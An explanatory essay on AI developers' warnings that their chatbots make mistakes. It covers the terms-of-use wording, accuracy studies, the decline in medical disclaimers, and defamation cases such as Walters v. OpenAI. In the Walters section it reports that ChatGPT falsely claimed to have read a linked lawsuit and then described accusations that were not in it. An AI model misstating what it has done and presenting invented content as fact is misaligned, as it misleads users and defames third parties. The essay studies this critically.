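# AI developers' warnings that their models make mistakes: effects on user trust and on legal liability

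## What AI developers say about their models' errors

AI developers, the companies that build and offer models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, warn users that the models can be wrong. Google Search provides a typical example. When someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, Google displays an AI Overview, a short answer from its Gemini model, above the links. The answer states a number of days matter-of-factly. Underneath it, Google puts the line "AI responses may include mistakes," as the technology news site The Decoder notes.

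A notice like that one, which is the same for every answer, is a *general warning*. It is a kind of *disclaimer*, a statement by which a developer declines to vouch for outputs or limits its responsibility for them. Companies issue disclaimers while selling the same models as capable assistants. People disagree about whether the warnings change what users believe and do, and whether they protect a developer from liability when a wrong answer harms someone. Courts have only begun to address the question of liability, mostly in first-instance or interim rulings.

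### Where the warnings appear

Users can hardly avoid a warning in the interface. Gemini's start page has carried one. Microsoft's design guidance page *Google Gemini* presents that notice as an example of how to make a system's limits clear, because it tells people that Gemini can make mistakes and encourages them to double-check. In the Transparency Note for its own assistant, Copilot, Microsoft (2026) states that it reminds users of possible mistakes in both the interface and the documentation.

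The terms of use, the contract that a person accepts by using the service, contain a longer version of the warning. The wording varies between OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025) and the *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the chatbot Grok. Google has similar language about Gemini on a help page, *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*.

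| Developer | Document and date of version | Admission | Instruction to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Terms of use, January 1, 2026 | "Output may not always be accurate" | Do not rely on output as "a sole source of truth"; evaluate it before using or sharing it |
| Anthropic | Consumer terms, October 8, 2025 | Outputs "may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate" | Do not rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy" |
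| Google | Gemini help page, undated | Gemini "can hallucinate and present inaccurate information as factual" | Double-check responses about people; do not rely on Gemini for professional advice |
| Microsoft | Copilot terms, October 24, 2025 | Copilot "can make mistakes" | Check the information "before you make decisions or act" |
| SpaceXSI | Consumer terms, October 27, 2026 | Outputs may contain "hallucinations" | Do "thorough research"; do not rely on output "as the truth" |

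OpenAI's text has not changed for most of the year. The *OpenAI Terms of Use* page on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' contracts, shows the same wording on October 21, 2026.

Developers differ more in what they tell users to do about errors than in how they admit to them. OpenAI asks people not to use an answer as their only source, which leaves them free to use it as one of several. Anthropic asks users to confirm any answer independently. A user who followed that literally would have to look up everything Claude told them, and few people would bother using Claude if they had to do that. Anthropic is also the most informative about why errors are hard to spot, since it mentions that a wrong output can look right because of its "level of detail or specificity."

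Some clauses go beyond warnings and forbid certain uses. OpenAI bars customers from using output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, such as decisions about credit, hiring, housing or medical care. Anthropic forbids relying on Claude to buy or sell securities. Developers also add disclaimers for new products. OpenAI added a section for its financial services in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*. Microsoft's Copilot terms contain the phrase "for entertainment purposes only", which the company has since treated as outdated, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*.

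*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six AI services as they stood on November 6, 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, the French Le Chat and the Chinese DeepSeek. Two annotators answered 59 questions about each service's documents, and an annotator with experience of legal texts settled disagreements. None of the six companies gave any assurance of accuracy, and all disclaimed warranties, the promises about quality that the law may add to a sale unless the seller rules them out, for both free and paying customers. The analysis took the viewpoint of a consumer in the European Union, so contracts elsewhere may differ in detail. The paper also cites earlier research in which consumers did not read such documents, finding them long and confusing, so the developers' most carefully worded warnings probably reach the fewest people.

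Product documentation gives more detail, but users have to look for it. Microsoft's Transparency Note warns that Copilot might "fabricate content that might sound reasonable but is factually inaccurate" and can misstate even the reputable web pages it draws on. Google's help page says Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources, so a user who doubts an answer cannot rely on Gemini to explain where it came from.

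Executives have been blunter in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the company's podcast in June 2025 that people trust ChatGPT to a very high degree even though AI hallucinates, and that they should trust the technology less. In November 2025, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the BBC that people should not blindly trust what AI tools tell them.

The last kind of warning is the *in-answer caveat*, a caution that the model writes inside a particular answer, such as advice to see a doctor. Unlike a line beneath the chat box, it can vary with the question. Developers use training and instructions to the model to shape how often these caveats appear, but they do not write each one.

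### Hallucination, trust and reliance

These errors are usually called *hallucinations*, meaning fluent, plausible statements by a model that are false or unsupported by its sources. They result from how the models write. ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer* reproduces the explanation in OpenAI's privacy policy that ChatGPT predicts the words most likely to come next, which are sometimes not the most accurate ones. For example, if a user asks for the birthday of a minor nineteenth-century painter, the model can supply a day, month and year that fit the pattern whether or not its training text ever contained the right date. A made-up date reads just like a correct one, so users can't tell from the style of the answer whether it is accurate.

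Google and Microsoft try to reduce the problem by having their models draw on web pages and link to them. This helps, but it also introduces another kind of error, since the model can link a claim to a page that does not contain it. Even if the claim is true, it counts as a hallucination under the second half of the definition, and a reader who follows the link will find nothing there to confirm it.

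*Trust* is how far a user believes the model will be right, and *reliance* is acting on the model's answer. The two can differ. Somebody in a hurry may act on an answer they half doubt, and somebody who thinks highly of a model may still look up a drug dose. *Overreliance* is acting on an answer that is wrong. *Verification* is checking an answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error.

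Altman and Pichai were talking about trust, while the contracts are mostly about reliance and verification. Anthropic asks its customers to confirm what Claude tells them before they rely on it, not to think poorly of Claude. This distinction matters when judging whether a warning works, because a notice could make people more sceptical in a survey without making them check anything. In its design guidance, Microsoft says Gemini's notice could reduce overreliance, but cautions that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them on a system's actual users.

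### How often the models err

The warning that a model "can make mistakes" doesn't indicate how often it makes them, since it is true of a product that fails once in ten answers and of one that fails once in ten thousand. At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a startup that makes software for detecting hallucinations, tried to measure how often Google's AI Overviews are wrong. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the company's method.

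Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of a little over 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers, which OpenAI compiled for testing models. Oumi's software entered the questions into Google and saved each Overview and the passages it cited. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether each Overview had answered the question correctly, and its own detection model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each claim. People checked a small sample of the results by hand. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 powered the Overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

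In the Gemini 3 round, Oumi could assess 1,609 Overviews, and about 91% of them contained the right answer. 630 Overviews (39%) were both correct and fully supported by the sources they linked to. Another 842 (57% of the correct ones) were correct but included at least one claim that the cited passages did not support.

In press coverage, The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives slightly different figures for the share of correct answers without full support: 37% for Gemini 2 and 56% for Gemini 3. These percentages come from a much smaller comparison, of 158 questions for which Oumi had usable Overviews from both models, and Webb describes them as shares of all 158 questions. As shares of the correct answers, they are roughly 42% and 60%. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 89% to 94%. The newer model was therefore right more often, but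 its links supported its answers less often, so users who follow the advice to double-check are less likely to find confirmation by clicking on the links. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources that Google cited.

Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". It objects that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA result on Google's own cleaned-up version of the test. This answers the complaint about wrong answers reasonably well, but not the complaint about what people search for, because the cleaned-up version draws on the same stock of hard trivia. Accuracy may well be higher on everyday searches, and could be higher or lower on requests for advice, which have no single correct answer.

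Oumi's sample is also not a random draw, even from SimpleQA, because it kept only the Overviews whose citations it could trace to an exact passage. It scored whether each Overview answered the question correctly, not whether the Overview's other claims were correct. Oumi also could not see what Google had given Gemini, which might have included other parts of the linked pages or pages that Google did not list. Readers cannot confirm an "unsupported" claim from the cited passage, which is a real defect, but Gemini did not necessarily make it up.

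beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes the New York Times as estimating that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than five trillion searches a year. This is the most alarming number to come out of the study and also the weakest, because it rests on two assumptions. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, so tens of millions of errors would require that a large share of all searches produce an Overview and that ordinary searches fail as often as SimpleQA's questions do. The 91% figure applies to hard trivia in one search product in early 2026.

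### The decline of caveats in medical answers

General warnings that models make mistakes are now standard, but medical disclaimers within answers have become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 with health questions and medical images, and counted how often the answers included a disclaimer.

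The 500 questions came from what people type into search engines and symptom checkers, and a physician reviewed them. There were 100 questions in each of five areas: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, the safety of medicines, mental health, and test results. The 1,500 images were 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, each with a plain question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" The researchers submitted every item three times to every model between February and April 2025. The years in their results are the years in which developers released the models.

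| Year of release | Answers to health questions with a disclaimer | Models behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 (16.5%), GPT-4 Turbo (14.7%), Grok Beta (6%) |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Several, including Gemini 1.5 Flash (57.2%), Claude 3 Opus (7.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.5%) |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.1%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.8%), GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 (none) |

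The direction of the trend is fairly clear, but its steepness depends on which models were sampled. The starting figure comes from a single model. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to more than half of its answers, while most other models of the time almost never did.

The study's definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional and that its answer is no substitute for professional advice, with phrases such as "I am an AI". They deliberately excluded sentences that merely suggest consulting a doctor, though such a suggestion is also a caveat, and arguably a more useful one than a statement about what the model is. The study therefore shows that explicit disclaimers nearly disappeared, but models may have kept suggesting a doctor as often as before, or more often.

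The researchers also accessed the models through the programming interfaces that software developers use, not the consumer apps, so their figures exclude the fixed warning beneath the chat box and anything the apps' own instructions add. They leave comparing the two routes to future research.

For images, the paper reports that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models from 2025, still included disclaimers in its answers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. A simple average over the four models would be about 10%. The decline at OpenAI is still clear, since GPT-4o's rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% in its May 2024 version to zero in its November version.

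As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, nobody outside the companies knows why this happened. They found that models that read the images more accurately added fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation). Developers might have judged that better models needed fewer cautions, or the correlation could reflect little more than the passage of time, since newer models are generally more accurate and add fewer disclaimers.

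Even when disclaimers were common, they were sometimes missing where a mistake would be most dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on the safety and interactions of medicines. Disclaimers on medical images matched the risk better, as models were more likely to add one to a scan with signs of disease than to a normal one. Sharma and colleagues want developers to put a disclaimer in every medical answer and fit it to the seriousness of the case. However, their study counted disclaimer phrases and did not test whether they change what readers do.

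### Three legal jobs for one sentence

OpenAI's sentence "Output may not always be accurate" can serve three different purposes in a legal dispute, and it may serve one well and another badly.

A developer's notice that its model makes mistakes can serve as a warning of danger. A company that sells a ladder or a medicine generally has to tell users about hazards they would not otherwise notice. A patient who took two drugs together because a model had wrongly called the combination safe might sue for *negligence*, which is failure to take reasonable care, or under *strict liability*, which does not depend on carelessness. In either case, the dispute could turn to whether the patient saw the warning, whether it described this sort of danger or only errors in general, and whether the developer could have fixed the problem instead of mentioning it. The notice can also help the patient, as evidence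 that the developer knew its model made such errors.

A developer's warning that its model makes mistakes can affect how readers understand the model's statements. This matters chiefly in defamation law, which protects people's reputations and depends on what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean. Suppose a model tells a user that a named plumber has a conviction for fraud, and the plumber has none. The developer can argue that a reader who had seen the warning would treat the sentence as something to check, not as a statement of fact. Because the argument depends on how the reader understands the sentence, it doesn't matter whether the plumber saw the warning.

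A warning can also form part of a contract that limits liability. OpenAI's sentence appears in the same document as a disclaimer of warranties and a *limitation of liability*, a term that caps or excludes what a company must pay if its product causes loss. Whether such terms are enforceable depends mainly on whether the user validly agreed to them and whether the law allows them. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge in their terms that some jurisdictions do not permit such exclusions. A user can be bound by a clause they never read, although a clause nobody reads is a poor warning. People may well see the line beneath the chat box, but seeing it does not mean they agree to a cap on damages. The plumber never signed up for the service and is not a party to the contract, so it would not ordinarily stop a claim.

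## The case that a warning gives users fair notice

Developers argue that their warnings give fair notice because people who know that a model makes mistakes can decide for themselves when to rely on it. OpenAI made this argument most fully when Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued it for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. OpenAI won in a Georgia trial court in May 2025.

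OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) asserts a "near universal consensus" that responsible users check a model's output before using or sharing it. It cites no survey for this, and agreement that people should check is not evidence that they do. Google made a similar argument in Munich in 2026, when two publishers sought an injunction over an AI Overview that associated them with scams. The regional court's decision (LG München I, 2026) records Google's argument that users generally know not to trust AI-generated information blindly and can check an Overview against its links. The court granted an interim injunction anyway, and Google told Xpert.Digital that it planned to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

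### Only the user knows what an answer is for

Someone who asks a chatbot for the melting point of lead might be settling a bet or about to melt some on a kitchen stove. The developer can't tell which from the question, but the user knows, and so knows how much a wrong answer would matter. OpenAI's terms in 2023 reflected this by telling people to evaluate output "as appropriate for your use case."

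OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) adds a technical reason. Its expert witness, Jules White, explained that a model answers within seconds and that a prompt makes sense only in context. A developer therefore cannot feasibly check whether each answer is accurate or fits what the user wanted, and checking live would destroy the speed that makes the product useful. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because a developer could check each answer before displaying it, using software like the Oumi detection model that Webb describes, though this would take time and money. The software would catch some errors but wouldn't reveal what the user meant to do with the answer.

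OpenAI also compared ChatGPT to the spellchecker in a word processor. In this comparison, the model produces draft language and whoever uses it takes "ultimate responsibility" for it. The comparison suits a journalist preparing an article, and the quoted phrase comes from OpenAI's policy on publishing output. The comparison suits other users less well. Most writers can recognise a bad spelling suggestion because they know which word they meant, but people often ask ChatGPT for facts because they don't know them.

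### An imperfect tool or no tool

People already rely on sources that are sometimes wrong, such as guidebooks, encyclopedias and well-read friends. A search tool that answers about 91% of hard trivia questions correctly, as Google's did in Oumi's test, is useful to anyone who keeps in mind that it gets the other 9% wrong. White testified that every major language model available to the public can hallucinate, and Walters offered no expert to contradict him. If no developer can sell an error-free model, a ban on imperfect ones would also deprive users of the correct answers those models give.

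Liability for every error could have the same effect as a ban. A service that answered a billion questions a day and got 1% of them wrong would make ten million errors daily. Even if very few of them hurt anyone, the developer would face a stream of claims that more care could not prevent. The Georgia judge accepted this reasoning. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes her as writing that under Walters's theory a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all", whatever care it took.

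A law clinic at New York University, which filed a brief in support of neither side, partly agreed. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025), the clinic warned that companies would struggle to offer these tools if a plaintiff could win merely by showing that they knew of the general risk of hallucinations. But it also urged the court to refuse OpenAI "categorical immunity", and suggested asking whether the plaintiff could name a reasonable design change that would have prevented the false statement. The impossibility of preventing every error is a good reason to reject strict liability, but not to excuse a developer that ignored a feasible fix.

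Google went further in Munich and argued that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search engines, but LG München I found that it had not substantiated this. A weaker version of the argument seems more likely to be true. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, argues that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement would encourage overly restrictive moderation. For example, a search company that feared lawsuits might stop summarising complaints about businesses, including true ones that save people from being cheated. Grünecker prefers the approach of a first-instance court in Berlin, which rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results days after the Munich ruling. The Berlin court reasoned that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites.

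### Rewarding candour

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. If that theory had succeeded, OpenAI's warnings would have counted as proof of its negligence, and other developers would have learned to disclose less. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praises the ruling for giving companies a reason to disclose their products' flaws and reduce errors, and journalists a reason to verify what a chatbot tells them.

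AEI's commentary before the ruling was more doubtful. In *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation*, Clay Calvert (2025) wrote that a business that escapes liability for defamation has no incentive to improve its product. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the judge's reasons. She found that the warnings would have stopped a reasonable reader in the journalist's position from taking the output as fact, and that there was no evidence OpenAI had been careless. A developer can satisfy the finding on warnings with a sentence beneath the chat box, but it has to keep working on accuracy to benefit from the finding on care. Goldman notes that if disclaimers alone defeat defamation claims, this whole kind of lawsuit is moot.

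Such a rule would also reward developers for disclosing rather little. Google would gain no further protection by adding to its notice an error rate or the topics on which errors are common. Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who begins every story by admitting that it might not be true. In their brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, they objected that libel law would look very different if "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough to avoid liability.

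### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

Economists of law generally hold that responsibility for losses like these should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In the Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider*, the law professor Irina Manta explains this principle and traces it to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who developed it in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If a railway can prevent crop fires with a $100 spark guard and the farmer can prevent them only by leaving a $1,000 strip of land unplanted, the railway should pay for the fires, because it will then buy the guard.

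Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this into a question for judges. The court would ask only which party was better placed to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, and to act on the result. It would then leave the loss with that party. Hirschoff and Calabresi contrasted this with a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, in which the court makes the comparison itself and finds people negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss.

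The principle seems to favour chatbot developers. The user knows the stakes and can often open a second source in a minute or two, while the developer would have to perfect a general-purpose model. The Walters case fits this well, since the journalist had the real lawsuit in his possession when ChatGPT misdescribed it. But the case is unusually easy, because the journalist was also a friend of Walters and sat on the board of the organisation that had filed the suit. The principle also doesn't always favour whoever issued the warning. Hirschoff and Calabresi designed their question as a test for strict liability, and a manufacturer is liable under it when the manufacturer is better placed to weigh the risk.

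### When a check is worth making

Users who take a warning seriously still have to decide which answers to check. Suppose that an answer is wrong with probability p, that acting on a wrong answer would cost the user L dollars, and that a check costs c dollars in time or money and catches an error with probability d. A user who doesn't check expects to lose p × L. A user who does check pays c and still loses L whenever the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when p × d × L is greater than c, or in other words when

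L > c / (p × d).

This is Hand's test applied to the user. The table shows the result for several cases. The 9% error rate is Oumi's figure for Google's AI Overviews, and 3% represents a more accurate model. The values of d and c are illustrative.

| Situation | Chance of error (p) | Chance that a check catches it (d) | Cost of a check (c) | Checking pays if the loss would exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
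| Quick search, current error rate | 9% | 80% | $2 | about $28 |
| Quick search, better model | 3% | 80% | $2 | about $83 |
| Quick search, error that is hard to spot | 9% | 10% | $2 | about $222 |
| Paid advice from a professional | 9% | 80% | $300 | about $4,170 |

At the current error rate, spending two minutes to check an answer is worthwhile for a user who could lose $400 on a tax deduction, because the check saves about $29 on average. For a user choosing a $5 sandwich it saves only 36 cents, which doesn't justify the time, so following Anthropic's instruction to confirm every answer would make people worse off. OpenAI's wording, which refers to what is appropriate for a use case, is closer to sensible advice.

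Better models also give people less reason to check. If $50 depends on an answer and the model has a 9% error rate, the user should check, and will act on a wrong answer 1.8% of the time because the check misses some errors. At a 3% error rate, checking is no longer worth the time, so the user acts on a wrong answer 3% of the time. The better model increases overreliance, but the user is still better off because the expected cost, including time spent checking, falls from $2.90 to $1.50. A defender of notice can fairly argue that an unchecked error often results from a sensible decision, and that a developer shouldn't have to pay for it just because the user didn't verify the answer.

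That defence covers only losses that fall on the user. If a chatbot falsely tells a homeowner that a local plumber has a fraud conviction, and the homeowner hires someone else, the plumber loses a job and the homeowner loses almost nothing. The homeowner has no financial reason to check, however clear the warning is. AEI's partial answer is that a journalist who might repeat a false claim has a strong reason to verify it, because someone defamed in a newspaper can sue the newspaper. That doesn't apply to the homeowner, who publishes nothing and can't be sued for believing the claim. OpenAI and Google both used the notice argument against people in the plumber's position, where it is least convincing.

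### Risks users cannot see and errors they cannot catch

The calculation also assumes that users know p, at least roughly, but even knowing the average error rate could mislead them. Suppose that a user asks 100 questions with $30 at stake on each. Ninety are easy, with a 1% chance of error, and 10 are hard, with an 81% chance, so the average error rate is 9%, as before. A user who cannot tell which questions are hard and checks every answer spends $200 to avoid $216 of losses, a gain of $16. If the user can tell and checks only the 10 hard ones, they spend $20 to avoid about $194 of losses, a gain of about $174. These numbers are invented, but they show that knowing which answers are risky can be worth far more than knowing only that some are.

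Users may not know the stakes either. Someone who asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix may not know that the wrong combination can produce a poisonous gas. They would need to know the answer already to judge how much harm a wrong one could do, which weakens the claim that users always understand their own situation best. Some technologists quoted by beSpacific worry that the average person may not realise that Google's Overviews need double-checking.

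Some errors are also very hard to catch. A summary of a lease can leave out the one clause that matters, and a tenant who checks every sentence of the summary will find them all correct. If a $2 check catches only one such error in ten, it isn't worth making unless more than $222 is at stake, and that threshold rises without limit as the chance of catching the error approaches zero. A warning about such errors gives users notice of a danger they cannot avoid at a reasonable cost. By Calabresi's principle, the loss should then fall on the developer if the developer can avoid it at a reasonable cost.

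Defenders of notice reply that users are also warned by their own experience and by caveats within the answers. The journalist in the Walters case had already received answers from ChatGPT that he called "flat-out fictional." ChatGPT also told him at first that it could not open the link to the lawsuit and that he should consult a legal professional, and OpenAI relied on this in its defence. But when he entered the link again, ChatGPT replied that it had read the document and described accusations that were not in it. A less knowledgeable user would have had to guess which reply to believe.

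Users' checks rarely catch some errors, but defenders of warnings say developers cannot catch them either. White testified that it is "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" a model might go wrong. Users who cannot judge an answer can still decline to act on it or, when enough is at stake, pay a professional, as they would have done before chatbots existed. This reply is reasonable for errors that nobody could foresee but weaker for errors that follow a pattern. A developer can test a model on thousands of questions, learn which subjects it handles badly and spread the cost over millions of customers, while an individual user would have to run the same tests alone.

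## The case that developers must answer for what their products say

Critics of the notice argument hold that a company should answer for what its AI tells people, even if it prints a warning beside the answer. Schneier and Sanders (2026), a security technologist and a data scientist, argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that a company would be liable for inaccuracies in search summaries written by people it hired, and should not be excused because software wrote them. They add that excusing it would encourage businesses to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI that costs less and relieves them of responsibility for mistakes.

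### Only the developer can change the model

A user who discovers an error can refuse to act on it but cannot remove it for other users. Schneier and Sanders give the example of Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing in Ontario because Google's AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. A concertgoer who checked the claim and found it false would have corrected only their own opinion, while Google can block the claim for everyone who searches his name.

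This argument is strong for errors that recur and weaker for an error that a model makes once, in reply to one person's wording. Suppose that a model gives a million people the same wrong answer about a medicine, and each spends $2 on a check that catches the error 80% of the time. Together they spend $2 million, and 200,000 still believe the answer. If the developer could correct the answer for $500,000, it would protect everyone for a quarter of what the checks cost. If only a thousand people received the answer, their checks would cost $2,000, and the correction would be hard to justify unless the mistake was dangerous.

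*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) concludes that careful prompts cannot guarantee a correct output or fully make up for flaws in a model's design. The paper divides responsibility among developers, users and the institutions that adopt AI, but argues that sharing responsibility does not lessen it. On this view, a user's carelessness does not reduce the developer's fault.

### Useful because people believe it

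Google puts its Overviews above the links so that people can get an answer without reading further. In Munich, it argued that users know not to trust such answers blindly. Critics find these positions hard to reconcile, because an Overview would save people no time if they opened the links before believing it. Bhardwaj writes in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that if the developer isn't liable, the whole burden of telling truth from falsehood falls on the reader.

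A developer can reply that a source may be useful without being fully believed, since people make plans around weather forecasts they know to be fallible. But a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tells people how far to rely on that particular forecast, while Google prints the same warning under an answer about leftover rice and an answer about a drug. It is therefore fair to criticize a company that wants users to accept its unqualified statements in daily life but wants a court to treat the same statements as unverified. This criticism becomes weaker as the answers give users more information about how reliable they are.

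Knowing that a model is fallible may not make people cautious. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues that a system that appears to reason can make users less vigilant even when they know it understands nothing.

### Standing by an answer only when it suits

Schneier and Sanders also object to companies that honour their systems' statements only when they want to. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, and the airline later refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument. Two Singapore lawyers make the same point about refunds in Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025), arguing that a business cannot let an AI speak for it and then write into its terms that it need not honour what the AI says.

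These examples involve deployers, businesses that put a model in front of their own customers. The principle is harder to apply to the developer of a general chatbot. Air Canada's customer reasonably assumed the chatbot was stating the airline's policy, but people who ask ChatGPT for the melting point of lead don't think they are getting OpenAI's official position. Schneier and Sanders say that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, and the deployer could arguably be the user when someone sends an agent to shop for them. Google's Overviews are closer to the airline's chatbot, because Google writes them on its own page without users asking for them.

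The philosopher Kenneth Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, accuses the industry of changing its account of what chatbots are to suit each lawsuit. Google told the Munich court that its AI only conveys what other people have written. Character Technologies, sued in Florida over a teenager's suicide, claimed free-speech protection for its chatbot's output, as if the chatbot were a speaker. The judge did not accept this defence and let the case proceed. (Bhardwaj describes the same case but wrongly names OpenAI as the defendant.) Boyd's charge would be stronger if a single company had taken both positions, since two companies with different products can disagree about what a chatbot is without hypocrisy.

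### The moral crumple zone

People often blame an accident on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

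At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators wrongly concluded there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and its autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they needed to lower it. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. News reports focused on the pilots, though Airbus had known of the icing problem and was already replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

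Elish notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. A general warning can work similarly. If the developer's duty is to tell people to check, the product has worked correctly once it displays the notice, and any later loss looks like the user's failure to check.

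Like the plant operators Elish describes, who had no gauge for the water level, chatbot users have nothing that shows them whether an answer is made up. Elish also cites research showing that pilots become less alert as automation does more of the flying, and a user who has had fifty good answers in a row may relax too. But most chatbot users have much more control than a pilot in a stall. Someone with a free afternoon to look into a tax deduction can consult the tax authority, ask an accountant or drop the idea. The comparison fits better when a user has neither time nor a clear head. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) applies Elish's term to people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, and they may be in no state to check the advice.

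Elish does not claim that every automated system has a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew something was wrong, so it seemed they could have stopped it. The contrast suggests that a notice that an answer may be wrong makes it look as though the user had a chance to intervene, even if no ordinary check would have caught the error.

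Elish writes about blame, not legal liability, and a court might well rule for a user whom everyone else considers foolish. But the two are connected, because people who think an accident was their own fault may never assert their rights. A user who lost money on a wrong answer and remembers the warning to double-check may not even complain.

### People who never agreed to the warning

A warning to the reader does little to protect the person the answer is about. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" and Anthropic's term that customers use its services "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK". A customer can accept a risk to their own money, but cannot accept a risk to the reputation of a plumber falsely accused of fraud in the model's output.

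A warning can make readers disbelieve the accusation and still fail to protect the plumber. A homeowner choosing between two plumbers who charge the same price has no reason to take even a 10% chance of hiring a fraudster. The accused plumber therefore loses the job even if the warning lowers the homeowner's confidence in the accusation from 90% to 10%.

American libel law partly reflects this. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy explains that someone who repeats a factual allegation to the public may be liable even after admitting that it might be inaccurate. The law makes an exception for people who protect a friend's interests, such as a man who tells a friend about a rumour that her employee is a thief. Labelling a story as fiction or parody may well be effective, because the reader then has no factual claim to believe. No developer labels its chatbot's answers as fiction, since few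 people would then use the chatbot to look things up. The Georgia judge in the Walters case did give weight to OpenAI's warnings, but the reader there was an unusually well-informed journalist.

### Whether a hedged answer is still an assertion

Boyd thinks that a reminder that anybody can err doesn't take back what the speaker said. In Boyd's example, a friend gives confident directions to a new restaurant and adds, "I'm only human, and none of us are perfect." The directions are wrong, and Boyd thinks the friend owes an apology and perhaps dinner. If a warning did turn an answer into something less than an assertion, a developer might say that it had never vouched for its model's answers.

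One explanation from the philosophy of language is that people normally take a flat statement to mean that the speaker knows it is true. Benton and van Elswyk (2020) observe in *Hedged Assertion* that "Jane left the party but I don't know that she did" sounds absurd, while adding "I believe" to the first half makes it sound fine. The hedge "I believe" withdraws the suggestion that the speaker knows. SpaceXSI comes close to the absurd version when it tells customers not to rely on output as the truth while its chatbot makes flat statements.

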